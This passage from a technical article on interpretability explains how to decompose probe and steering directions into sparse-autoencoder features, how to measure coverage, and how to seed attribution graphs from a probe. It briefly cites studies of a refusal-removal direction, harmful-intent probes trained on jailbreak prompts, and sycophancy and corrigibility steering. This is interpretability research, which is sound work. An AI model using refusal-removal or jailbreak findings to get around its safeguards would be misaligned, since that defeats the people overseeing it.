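minimise ½‖θ − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the SAE encoder as an approximation to this problem that takes little compute, and notes that the lasso has a unique solution under mild conditions on the dictionary. But that solution depends on λ. In the example, the coefficients are 0.96 − 2.5λ and −0.6 + 2.5λ for λ below 0.24. The second coefficient reaches zero at λ = 0.24, and the first reaches zero at λ = 0.6. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain, so it makes sense to select features with the lasso and then refit their coefficients without the penalty.

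| Procedure | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with thresholds at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine ranking (scores, not coefficients) | 0.6 | −0.024 | 0 |
| Non-negative coding, negligible penalty | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.6 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 0.96 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0 |

Most evidence on which algorithm works best with real dictionaries comes from activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoders of several SAEs and compared the trained encoder with three iterative algorithms. Orthogonal matching pursuit handled activations that no exact sparse sum could reproduce better than the other two did. The paper suggests that choosing one feature at a time tolerates this inexactness better than revising the whole set at every step. A probe direction probably has no exact sparse sum either,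 so this is a reason to try orthogonal matching pursuit first.

A stronger algorithm doesn't necessarily describe the model better. Smith compared feature activations from gradient pursuit with those from the encoder. The two agreed closely when a feature was strongly active, but barely correlated when it was weakly active. It isn't clear which method was right about the weak activations, or whether they mean anything. Small coefficients in a decomposition of θ may be similarly unreliable.

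### Encoding the examples first

If θ is a difference of means, the examples behind it are usually still available. The SAE can then encode each example separately, which is the job it was trained for, and the subtraction can come afterwards. Let āᵢ₊ and āᵢ₋ be the average activations of feature i on the positive and negative examples, and ε̄₊ and ε̄₋ the average reconstruction errors. The decoder's constant offset cancels, leaving

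θ = μ₊ − μ₋ = Σ (āᵢ₊ − āᵢ₋)dᵢ + (ε̄₊ − ε̄₋)

Each feature's coefficient is the difference between its two averages, and is negative when the feature fires more on the negative examples. Mayne and colleagues proposed this procedure to avoid both problems but didn't test it. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses a variant that also averages feature activations over all the tokens in each example before subtracting.

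The sum is rarely sparse, because thousands of examples may activate thousands of features. Most of these have a small average difference, so the researcher has to decide where to cut the list. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept a feature at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B-it only if it fired on at least some examples of one class and on none of the other. This gives a clean list, but one stray activation is enough to exclude a feature that otherwise separates the classes very well, and larger datasets make stray activations more likely. A cut-off on the size of the average difference is less sensitive to them.

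Encoding first has other limits. Each coefficient depends on two sets of SAE errors, as Mayne and colleagues point out. The identity also holds only for a difference of means. A logistic-regression probe trained on the same examples has different weights, so subtracting average feature activations would decompose the difference of means instead of the probe direction.

Different procedures sometimes select the same features. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* studied a refusal direction θ in Phi-3 Mini. The direction came from the difference in weights between the original model and a version modified not to refuse. Gradient pursuit expressed it with two features, both related to refusal. An algorithm for the lasso selected the same two, as did encoding harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting the averages, even though θ hadn't come from those prompts. Agreement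 with the prompt-based method is better evidence than agreement between two fitting algorithms with similar objectives, but it concerns only one direction.

The sycophancy vector in the same work was harder to interpret. Gradient pursuit returned one feature that fired on answers, some of them incorrect, one that seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and one for multiple-choice questions. For two Gemma models, the authors couldn't find any sparse combination that reproduced the effects of sycophancy steering. It may not be possible to express some directions using only a few features from a given dictionary.

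### Changing the dictionary

Other researchers have responded to the two problems by training different SAEs. The small SAE in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because it is trained on differences between activations. Each difference is an activation from the positive dataset minus the most similar activation from the negative one. The SAE has 16 features, about four of which are active at a time.

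*Disentangling Steering Vectors* tested whether these features were more coherent than the plain difference of means by steering two models with each vector on 128 instructions. A language model named the most prominent concept that steering added to each response, and the similarity between a vector's concept names was its score. On a medical dataset, the differences of means scored between 0.143 and 0.205, while the new features averaged between 0.329 and 0.455. On a dataset of unsafe responses, the new features scored higher on average in three of four settings. In the fourth, the difference of means was already narrowly about cyberattacks. Part of the improvement came from discarding incoherent features before the comparison.

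This SAE still has non-negative coefficients, but the restriction matters less because the differences it is trained on already have the right signs. Some of its features for the unsafe direction represented refusing requests or calling them illegal. A large general SAE might not have revealed that the "unsafe" vector also contained refusal. The new features have a serious drawback for circuit tracing because they belong to a dictionary built for one dataset and are not nodes in a graph built from an existing transcoder.

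Zhu and colleagues address the sign problem instead. Their SAE keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can cover two opposites. In their example, a feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report lower reconstruction error than standard SAEs at most sparsity levels on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the same two designs on Pythia-160M and an image model and found the reverse. It suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. Allowing negative activations still doesn't make θ a suitable input, because the encoder has offsets learned from ordinary activations. It would be safer to encode the examples first or use pursuit.

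### Why the list is not unique

Suppose the example's dictionary had one more feature, e = (0, 1, 0, 0). Then

0.6 d₁ − 0.48 e = (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0)

Because d₂ = 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 e, this approximation equals 0.96 d₁ − 0.6 d₂, and it uses the same number of features. Any weighted average of the two solutions would fit equally well. Matching pursuit would now select e instead of d₂ at the second step, because e has the larger dot product with the remainder in absolute value. The lasso would also select e, because the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.08 instead of 1.56. A feature can therefore drop out of the list because the SAE learned an additional feature, even if θ and the model stay the same.

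Real dictionaries offer far more alternatives. With 16,384 decoder vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions, there are at least 14,080 independent ways to combine decoder vectors so that they sum to zero. Adding any such combination to a solution leaves θ̂ unchanged. Requiring a solution to use few features rules out nearly all of these alternatives, but two short lists of features can still fit almost equally well. A unique lasso solution is the only list that minimises a particular objective at a particular λ, which doesn't show that the model uses those features.

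The accuracy of θ̂ means little without the number of features it took. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates a classical result that matching pursuit, given enough steps, reproduces everything within the span of the dictionary. The decoder vectors of an overcomplete dictionary usually span the whole space, so pursuit will eventually reproduce any vector, including a random one.

Strongly correlated decoder vectors make the coefficients even harder to interpret. In the example, the cosine between d₁ and d₂ is only 0.6. If d₂ were instead (0.995, 0.1, 0, 0), almost parallel to d₁, the same approximation would need about 5.4 d₁ − 4.8 d₂. These large coefficients nearly cancel, and a small change in θ would alter both a lot. Only the small difference between the features matters, so it would be a mistake to read them as two powerful concepts.

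SAE training discourages such pairs to some extent. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), single-step encoders favour dictionaries with nearly perpendicular vectors, while matching pursuit can handle correlated ones. But dense clusters still occur, and *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that steering along a feature in one also activates its neighbours. When a sparse fit picks one feature from such a cluster, that feature's coefficient should count as evidence for the whole cluster.

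### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs tend to divide a concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. In one layer-0 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens that begin with "l" and tokens that begin with "L". The sum for a "starts with L" direction would need both features, though usually only one would be active on a given token. This split is fairly harmless because a reader can recognise the two features as parts of one concept.

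Large SAEs also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one for a blue square, which is sparser. A direction for "blue" would have one term in the small dictionary and at least three in the large one.

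Leask and colleagues found the same kind of merging in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also added features from larger GPT-2 SAEs to smaller ones, and found that some carried information the smaller SAEs had missed altogether. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more of θ but give a less readable list of features. They recommend trying several sizes, which is also an easy way to check whether an interpretation of θ depends on the dictionary.

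Absorption is more troublesome because it makes the features' names misleading. When one concept always implies another, an SAE can activate one fewer feature by using the specific feature to represent both. Chanin and colleagues found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that appeared to represent "starts with S", but it didn't fire on the token "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main feature's activation on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

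To check that this component mattered, they switched off the "short" feature and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right first letter. The effect was much larger than for any other feature. When they removed the probe direction from the feature's decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect vanished. So on this token, the "short" feature supplied the information that the word starts with S.

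A sparse decomposition of the "starts with S" probe would probably include the main "starts with S" feature and omit the one for "short". This would be a reasonable general description of θ, but it would be wrong about what produces the score on the token "short". Absorption can also create misleading negative coefficients. If a decoder vector combines "short" with "starts with S", isolating the meaning of "short" requires subtracting the "starts with S" feature. The negative coefficient would only correct for that combination and wouldn't mean that the two concepts are opposites.

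### SAE features and transcoder features

An SAE trained on the residual stream at the probe's layer is the natural dictionary for θ, because it learns to reconstruct the whole activation. A transcoder's decoder vectors describe only what an MLP writes, so they may miss any part of θ that comes from token embeddings or attention outputs. For example, a toxicity direction at an early layer may come largely from the embeddings of swear words, and a transcoder could then cover θ poorly even if it reconstructed every MLP perfectly.

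Decomposing a direction at layer 20 with transcoders also requires considering decoder vectors from all earlier layers. With 163,840 features per layer, 20 layers would supply more than three million candidates, which makes non-uniqueness far worse than with a single SAE. For a cross-layer transcoder, the vector to use for each feature is the sum of its decoder vectors for the layers up to the probe's layer.

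A transcoder feature at one token may also affect the score at another through an attention head, which transforms the feature's output as it moves it between tokens. The vector that reaches the probe may then be very different from the original decoder vector. Fitting θ with raw decoder vectors would miss this route, whereas an attribution graph includes it.

A transcoder's encoder reads the input of an MLP, so a high cosine between θ and an encoder vector points to a feature that may use the concept later. Tracing the origins of θ requires the features that write it. Confusing the two kinds of feature is less likely with an SAE, because its encoder and decoder both work on the same activation.

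### Choosing a procedure

When θ is a difference of means and the examples are available, it is usually best to encode the examples before taking the difference. The signs then come from observed activations, so there is no need to guess whether θ subtracts one feature or adds its opposite. Running orthogonal matching pursuit on the same θ is a useful check. Features that both methods select, and that reappear in a dictionary of another size, are the safest to interpret.

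For logistic-regression weights and vectors whose source examples are unavailable, suitable methods are signed orthogonal matching pursuit, run with several values of k, or the lasso followed by refitting. Ranking features by cosine similarity is enough to find a leading feature or to spot near-duplicates in the resulting list. Non-negative coding suits a vector that is a sum of active features, such as an average activation with the decoder's offset removed, but not a difference between activations. Passing θ itself through a standard encoder is of little use, except perhaps to provide starting values for an optimiser. An SAE trained on differences is better suited to editing a steering vector than to tracing its origins.

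Score decomposition doesn't use these coefficients, so a sensible approach to circuit tracing is to use the residual-stream SAE to describe what θ contains and to seed the transcoder graph with θ itself.

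## Measuring how much of the direction is covered

Each of these procedures returns a list of features, even if the list describes θ badly. A researcher can measure how much of the vector, the probe score, or the steering effect the features reproduce. These three shares can differ widely for the same θ and dictionary, so "80% covered" means little unless we know which share it refers to.

### The geometric share

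The geometric share compares squared lengths:

geometric share = ‖θ̂‖² / ‖θ‖²

If the coefficients come from a least-squares fit, the remainder r is perpendicular to θ̂, so their squared lengths add up to ‖θ‖². The share then lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared cosine of the angle between θ and θ̂. In the example, the non-negative solution 0.6 d₁ covers 36% of θ, and the signed solution 0.96 d₁ − 0.6 d₂ covers 59%. The signed solution leaves r = (0, 0, 0, 0.64), which accounts for the other 41%.

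The formula fails for unrefitted coefficients. It gives 36% after one step of matching pursuit and 23% after two, even though the second step shortens the remainder. The right quantity in this case is 1 − ‖r‖²/‖θ‖², which rises from 36% to 51%. Cosines also need care because they make coverage look higher than shares do. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to a share of 59%, and a cosine of 0.5 to only 25%.

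The main problem with the geometric share is that adding features can raise it, because a long enough list reproduces any vector. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, therefore uses the number of features as its measure. It fits each concept vector with an objective that rewards a high cosine and penalises the expected number of nonzero coefficients, and adjusts the balance between the two. It considers the SAE to contain a concept if the fit needs few features.

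The share of θ that a set of features covers needs a baseline, even when the number of features is reported. Suppose θ and 16,384 decoder vectors all pointed in random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the sizes of the Gemma 2 2B dictionary in the previous section. Picking the features best aligned with θ and refitting their coefficients would cover roughly 6% of θ with 10 features, 30% with 100 and 64% with 500. Covering 30% with 100 features would therefore be no evidence that the dictionary had learned anything about the concept, but covering 30% with 10 would be a good result. Real decoder vectors aren't random, so the researcher should measure the baseline by running the same procedure on random directions with the real dictionary.

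The example does badly by this standard. Its three features span three of the four dimensions, so they would cover 75% of a random direction on average, but they cover only 59% of θ.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and SAE features mostly capture the high-variance ones. A harder baseline is to shuffle the labels on the probe's training examples, recompute θ and decompose the result. This shuffled direction comes from the same activations but is unrelated to the concept. If the dictionary covers it as well as it covers the real θ, the coverage reflects the kind of text in the dataset.

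One can also randomise the dictionary. In the same 2024 update as Conmy and Nanda's steering experiments, Lewis Smith replaced an SAE's decoder with random vectors, which reconstructed activations very poorly at the same sparsity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. Probes that used the best five features were only 3–8% worse with these SAEs than with fully trained ones. The two results are compatible, because a trained encoder can do a lot to compensate for a random decoder. But the second suggests that good probing results are weak evidence for the quality of the decoder vectors, the only part of the SAE that a decomposition of θ relies on.

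### The score share

A direction can be long in dimensions where activations hardly vary, and those dimensions contribute almost nothing to differences in the score. The score share takes this into account. Let x̂ be the SAE's reconstruction of x and ε its error, so that θᵀx = θᵀx̂ + θᵀε. Over a set of prompts,

Var(θᵀx) = Var(θᵀx̂) + Var(θᵀε) + 2 Cov(θᵀx̂, θᵀε)

The same formula holds if the researcher keeps x and splits θ instead:

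Var(θᵀx) = θ̂ᵀΣθ̂ + rᵀΣr + 2 θ̂ᵀΣr

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The first version measures what survives when all the features active on each prompt stand in for x. The second measures what survives when a fixed list of features stands in for θ. They can differ a lot in practice, because features outside the fixed list may be active, and features on it may not be.

The cross term can be nonzero because the scores of θ̂ and r can be correlated even though least squares makes the two vectors perpendicular. If the four entries of the example's activations varied independently and by equal amounts, the cross term would be zero and θ̂ would account for 59% of the variance, the same as its geometric share. If the first and fourth entries instead have a correlation of −0.5, the variance of θ̂ᵀx is 96% of the full score's variance, the variance of rᵀx is 66%, and the cross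 term subtracts 62%. Reporting only the 96% would suggest that the remainder hardly matters, although leaving it out changes the score substantially.

A safer definition counts everything that the approximation gets wrong:

score share = 1 − Var(θᵀε) / Var(θᵀx)

With rᵀx in place of θᵀε, this measure is 34% in the correlated case. It can be negative if the errors vary more than the score does. A constant error does not affect it, which is reasonable for a classifier because adjusting the threshold can correct for such an error.

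Single prompts are worse still for judging coverage. Take x = (6.2, 1.6, 1, 1.5), for which the score is

θᵀx = 3.72 − 0.768 + 0 + 0.96 = 3.912

The signed approximation contributes 2.952 of the score and r contributes 0.96, or 25%. The best reconstruction of x from the three features is (6.2, 1.6, 1, 0), which also gives 2.952, so the two ways of splitting the score agree here.

| Approximation | Geometric share | Score on x | Fraction of the full score |
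|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative: 0.6 d₁ | 36% | 3.72 | 95% |
| Signed: 0.96 d₁ − 0.6 d₂ | 59% | 2.952 | 75% |

The worse approximation gives a score closer to the correct one because the two terms it leaves out, −0.768 and 0.96, nearly cancel. They wouldn't nearly cancel on a prompt with a different second entry.

A reconstruction can preserve most of the variance in a probe's scores and still classify poorly. For example, most of the variation in a toxicity score might come from sentence length or topic, and a reconstruction could preserve that variation while losing the small part that separates toxic text from harmless text. The researcher should therefore also apply θ to the reconstructions and measure how well it still separates the classes.

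### What SAE reconstructions lose

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team came close to measuring this coverage. They trained probes at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The 4,046 training examples included harmful and harmless requests, jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless tasks built on harmful text, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

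The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. They then trained a second probe on the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much lower its AUROC was.

| SAE | Loss in training | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
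|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions lose almost nothing on familiar data, but they raise the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from about 0.1% to about 5% on unfamiliar data. A researcher who measured the score share only on the probe's own test set would have missed this increase.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. The second probe could find a new direction in the reconstructions, so the table shows how much information about harmful intent survives in any direction. Tracing a particular θ requires keeping θ fixed and judging the loss from the original probe's scores, and that loss could well be larger. The SAE may also work less well on unusual text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that inputs unlike the training data activate more SAE features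 and often have larger reconstruction errors. Part of the 0.048 may therefore come from generally poor reconstructions of unusual prompts rather than from a missing piece of the concept.

Probes restricted to a few features lost more performance. Smith and colleagues found that no single feature could fit even the training set properly. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on familiar test data, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. They had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe using a handful of meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Partly because of these results, the team moved away from basic research on SAEs.

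Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested few-feature probes much more widely, on 113 binary classification tasks with activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, picking the best method for each task on validation data and scoring it on separate test data. When they added the SAE probes to the five standard methods, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

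These probes use feature activations rather than reconstructions, so their results don't directly give a score share, but they show how much a short list of features can miss. One feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Anyone decomposing a "living room" direction on English text would find that this feature covered it almost completely.

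*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result. A linear probe predicted the angular error of the model's reconstructions with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the paper's validation tests for the same task. The comparison is a little unfair, since the probe was trained on the labels and could combine all 256 dimensions. Because a probe direction can combine dimensions this way, its decomposition may need many features.

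### The behavioural share

For a steering vector, the share that matters is how much of its effect on the output θ̂ keeps:

behavioural share = effect of adding αθ̂ / effect of adding αθ

The effect might be the increase in the fraction of outputs that show the target behaviour. θ̂ is usually shorter than θ (0.77 against 1 in the example), so adding it with the same α gives a weaker push. Using the same α is right for measuring what θ̂ contributes to the effect of θ. To test whether θ̂ points in an equally good direction for steering, the researcher should first scale it to the same length as θ. Stronger steering tends to damage the model's writing, so a fair comparison of either kind also has to measure that damage.

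The behavioural share can't be calculated from the other two. If later layers in the example use only the fourth entry of the activation, all of the steering effect comes from r and none from θ̂, even though θ̂ covers 59% of θ. If they use only the first entry, θ̂ has the full effect.

Conmy and Nanda's 2024 experiments on GPT-2 XL are an early comparison that many later studies refer to. For each vector, they tried a range of strengths and plotted how often the output contained words from a target list against how much the vector raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary text. The SAEs had 131,072 features, with about 60 active at a time.

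Their anger vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm" before layer 20. The strongest feature on the last token of "Anger" clearly represented anger, but accounted for only 16% of the total feature activation there. Adding that feature alone steered better than adding the full vector, producing more angry words for the same damage. The number of angry words peaked when the feature was added at just over 30 times its original activation. A single component of a vector can therefore have a behavioural share above 100%.

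The wedding vector gave the opposite result. Conmy and Nanda encoded the two sentences behind it separately and subtracted one reconstruction from the other, so the new vector differed from the original only by the SAE's reconstruction error. It steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at very low or high ones. Keeping only the features they could interpret made steering worse than the original at every strength. But the original vector steered better after they removed two features that responded to the spaces used as padding. Apparently, the SAE missed part of the vector that helped steering, and two of the features it did capture hurt it. They didn't consider the SAE very good, since most of its features never fired, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

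Other reconstructions have done much worse. Mayne and colleagues describe work by Kharlapenko and colleagues on task vectors, which are steering vectors that get a model to perform a task such as translating from English to Spanish. Passing these vectors through an SAE made them much less effective, which Kharlapenko and colleagues attributed to reconstruction error. Because encoders handle differences between activations poorly, such a low behavioural share may be due more to the encoder than to the dictionary. Refitting the coefficients with pursuit before steering would separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

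Steering experiments need random controls as much as geometric comparisons do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, first 5 at six strengths and then 50 at the most important strength. These controls show how a push of that size in an arbitrary direction affects the output. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) splits a task vector into two components and a perpendicular residual, then searches for the best weight between 0 and 2 for each component while leaving the residual unchanged. Tuning two weights might improve almost any vector, so the paper also splits the same task vector along two random directions and runs the same search, repeating this for five random draws. An improvement supports the proposed components only if it is larger than the improvement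 from tuning the random ones.

### Noise or missing signal

If the shares are low, the remainder could be noise that θ picked up from the probe's training data, in which case dropping it would make both the probe and the graph cleaner. It could also be part of the concept that the dictionary lacks, and then a graph of θ̂ would leave out something the model uses.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, argue that concept vectors contain a lot of noise, which SAEs can help separate from the signal. They score each SAE feature by how much its average activation differs between positive and negative examples, relative to its variance within the classes. They multiply the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the other features unchanged, reconstruct all the examples, and compute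 the concept vector from the reconstructions.

With Llama-3.1-8B, this improved the success rate for all six concepts they tested, including sycophancy, corrigibility and political speech, and for both logistic-regression-style probes and differences of means. The gains in their table range from 2 to 16 percentage points, which is one to eight more successful prompts out of the 50 tested per concept. They tried 35 combinations of k and m, while for the plain vectors they tuned only the steering strength. A control that amplified k randomly chosen features, with the same search over m, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra tuning. Their closest check to this was to also amplify features outside the best k, which usually made steering worse but sometimes made no difference.

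More importantly for coverage, the method never removes the remainder. After rebuilding each example, Zhao and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back. The new activation is therefore

h′ = h + (m − 1) Σ aⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features. For a difference of means, the new vector is

θ′ = θ + (m − 1) Σ (āⱼ₊ − āⱼ₋)dⱼ

All of the old θ is still there, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. With m between 10 and 100, that part has relatively less weight, but so do all the features outside the selection, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two was hurting steering. The results are decent evidence that giving more weight to relevant features improves steering, but they don't show that the uncovered part of θ is noise. The dictionary can itself represent noise, as the padding features in the wedding vector show.

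Kantamneni and colleagues ran a better test, although they designed it for another purpose. If the part of θ outside a few good features were mostly noise, restricting a probe to those features should help most when the training data are scarce or mislabeled. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and separately flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting.

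One exception was a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature that fired on ungrammatical text did better than a probe with 128 features, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. Logistic regression seems to have learned some of the labelling mistakes, while the single feature hadn't. However, all three were about equally accurate overall against the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences, and dropping the rest of the direction removed about as much signal as noise.

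The DeepMind results also suggest that the reconstructions are missing signal. Smith and colleagues distinguish patterns specific to the training examples, patterns that hold across one kind of dataset but not elsewhere, and patterns that really indicate the concept. Removing either of the first two shouldn't make a probe worse on unfamiliar data, but the reconstructions lost the most performance there. Smith and colleagues favor a mixture of explanations, including that the dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is more optimistic about SAEs and claims that they can beat simple baselines at steering, but it also warns that SAE features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive.

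A low share can also mean that the dictionary contains the signal but the list of features is too short. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, one reader points out that even an ideal SAE might do badly with 16 features if the concept is made up of many simpler ones. A probe on raw activations can combine any number of them.

The researcher can separate these explanations by testing the remainder directly. They compute θ separately on each half of the training data and compare the two remainders. Sampling noise should differ between the halves, while anything systematic should appear in both. They then use rᵀx alone as a probe score, first on held-out examples from the same dataset and then on a dataset built differently. They do the same with θᵀε, the part of the score that is missing even when every active feature is included.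 Finally, they steer with r and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

| Result | Most likely explanation of the remainder |
|---|---|
| The two halves give nearly perpendicular remainders, and rᵀx doesn't separate held-out examples | Sampling noise |
| rᵀx separates held-out examples but fails on the new dataset | An accidental difference between the classes |
| rᵀx works on the new dataset but θᵀε doesn't | The list is too short |
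| Both work on the new dataset, and r steers better than random vectors | Concept signal that the dictionary lacks |

If θ comes from logistic regression, the researcher should also compare the accuracy of θᵀx and θ̂ᵀx on new data before discarding any of the remainder, because the weights may include components that only cancel interference. In the earlier two-sensor example, the ideal weights were (1, −1) and the second sensor recorded only a heartbeat. If a dictionary covered the first weight and missed the second, the remainder's score rᵀx would be −d, which doesn't depend on the signal. The missing weight would show up in both halves of the training data, but rᵀx wouldn't separate the classes on either dataset. Discarding the remainder would still make the probe worse, because the score would become s + d.

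## Computing an attribution graph from the direction

A probe score is a dot product, like a logit, so a researcher can start an attribution graph from it without decomposing θ. Even if a sparse fit covers only half of θ, the graph can start from all of θ.

### The edge-weight formula

In an ordinary graph, most edges run from one feature to another. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

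A(s→t) = aₛ Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that the source writes to, from its own layer up to the last one before the target's. The terms are:

- aₛ, the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- dₛ(ℓ), the decoder vector that the source adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term.
- eₜ, the encoder vector of the target feature.
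- J(ℓ), a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. It carries eₜ backwards from the target's layer and token position to the source's position at layer ℓ.

The Jacobian sums the contributions of every path between the two places through residual connections and attention heads, including paths from earlier tokens. The attention patterns are frozen, so the graph can't show what produced them.

Token embeddings and error nodes have no separate activation and decoder vector. Their edges use the whole vector v that they add to the residual stream:

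A(s→t) = vᵀ J eₜ

Both kinds of node have outgoing edges only, so the trace stops when it reaches one.

Some later papers print the formula without aₛ, including Palit and colleagues and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Unless the decoder vector in these versions already includes the activation, the result is the effect per unit of activation, which Ameisen and colleagues call the weight. A feature with a large weight has a small edge if it barely fires, so ranking features by weight can give a very different order from ranking them by edge.

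### Putting θ in place of the encoder vector

A probe seed changes only the target. The encoder vector eₜ becomes θ, and the Jacobian now starts from the probe's layer and token position:

A(s→θ) = aₛ Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) θ

The sum now covers every MLP that writes to the residual stream before the probe reads it. For a probe on the output of block 14, this includes the MLP in block 14. The graph cannot include anything from later layers or tokens, so it is usually smaller than a graph of the next-word prediction.

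The seed's incoming edges add up to the probe score, apart from constant offsets. Unlike a feature, a probe has no activation function that sets low values to zero, so this holds whether the score is high, low or negative. A researcher can therefore use the same method to trace toxic prompts that the probe missed and those it flagged, and look for the features that lowered the score on the missed ones.

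In the running example, three nodes contribute to the activation x = (6.2, 1.6, 1, 1.5). Each node's vector below already includes its activation and the effect of any attention heads between it and the probe. The direction is still θ = (0.6, −0.48, 0, 0.64).

| Node | Vector added at the probe's position | Edge to θ | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | (5, 0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 77% |
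| Feature B | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0.5) | 0.272 | 7% |
| Error node | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.64 | 16% |
| Total | (6.2, 1.6, 1, 1.5) | 3.912 | 100% |

Feature A also writes to the third dimension, but θ is zero there, so that part doesn't affect its edge. Feature B adds a vector about twice as long as the error node's, yet its edge is less than half the size, because its three nonzero entries contribute 0.72, −0.768 and 0.32, which mostly cancel. A small edge can therefore mean either that a feature writes very little to the dimensions where θ is nonzero or that its contributions there cancel.

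### Tracing step by step

The appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the computation for features and logits. With a probe seed, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the feature activations, attention patterns and normalisation factors, and subtract each transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output to get the error vectors.
2. Treat the attention patterns, normalisation factors and feature activations as constants, so that gradients don't pass through them.
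3. Compute θᵀx at the chosen layer and position, and run one backward pass from that number. This is equivalent to placing θ there as the gradient.
4. At each earlier MLP output, take the dot product of the gradient with every active feature's decoder vector and multiply by the feature's activation. Do the same with the error vectors and token embeddings, which need no multiplication.
5. Choose an active feature from the graph, place its encoder vector at the point where its transcoder reads, and run another backward pass to find its own inputs. Repeat for the other features.
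6. Prune the result.

One pass is enough to compute all the edges into θ because the gradient at a given place is the same for every feature that writes there. Once the software has this gradient, it needs only a dot product to compute each edge.

The constants in step 2 also limit each edge to a direct effect. If a slur feature activates a contempt feature, and the contempt feature raises the probe score, the graph shows this as two consecutive edges. If the step 2 values weren't held constant, the slur feature's edge to θ would include its effect through the contempt feature, and the same contribution would count twice.

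Step 5 takes most of the time because the number of backward passes grows with the number of active features. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, so a 30-token prompt has about 2,600. With 256 targets per batch, that requires 11 passes, or fewer if the probe is at an early layer. Long prompts are harder because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

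Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by working back from the output with a queue of features, ranked by their estimated influence on the output. They compute the inputs of the most influential features first. The same approach works from a probe if the queue ranks features by their influence on θ.

### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, both direct and indirect. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide each target's incoming edges by their total. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of one, two, three or more steps is

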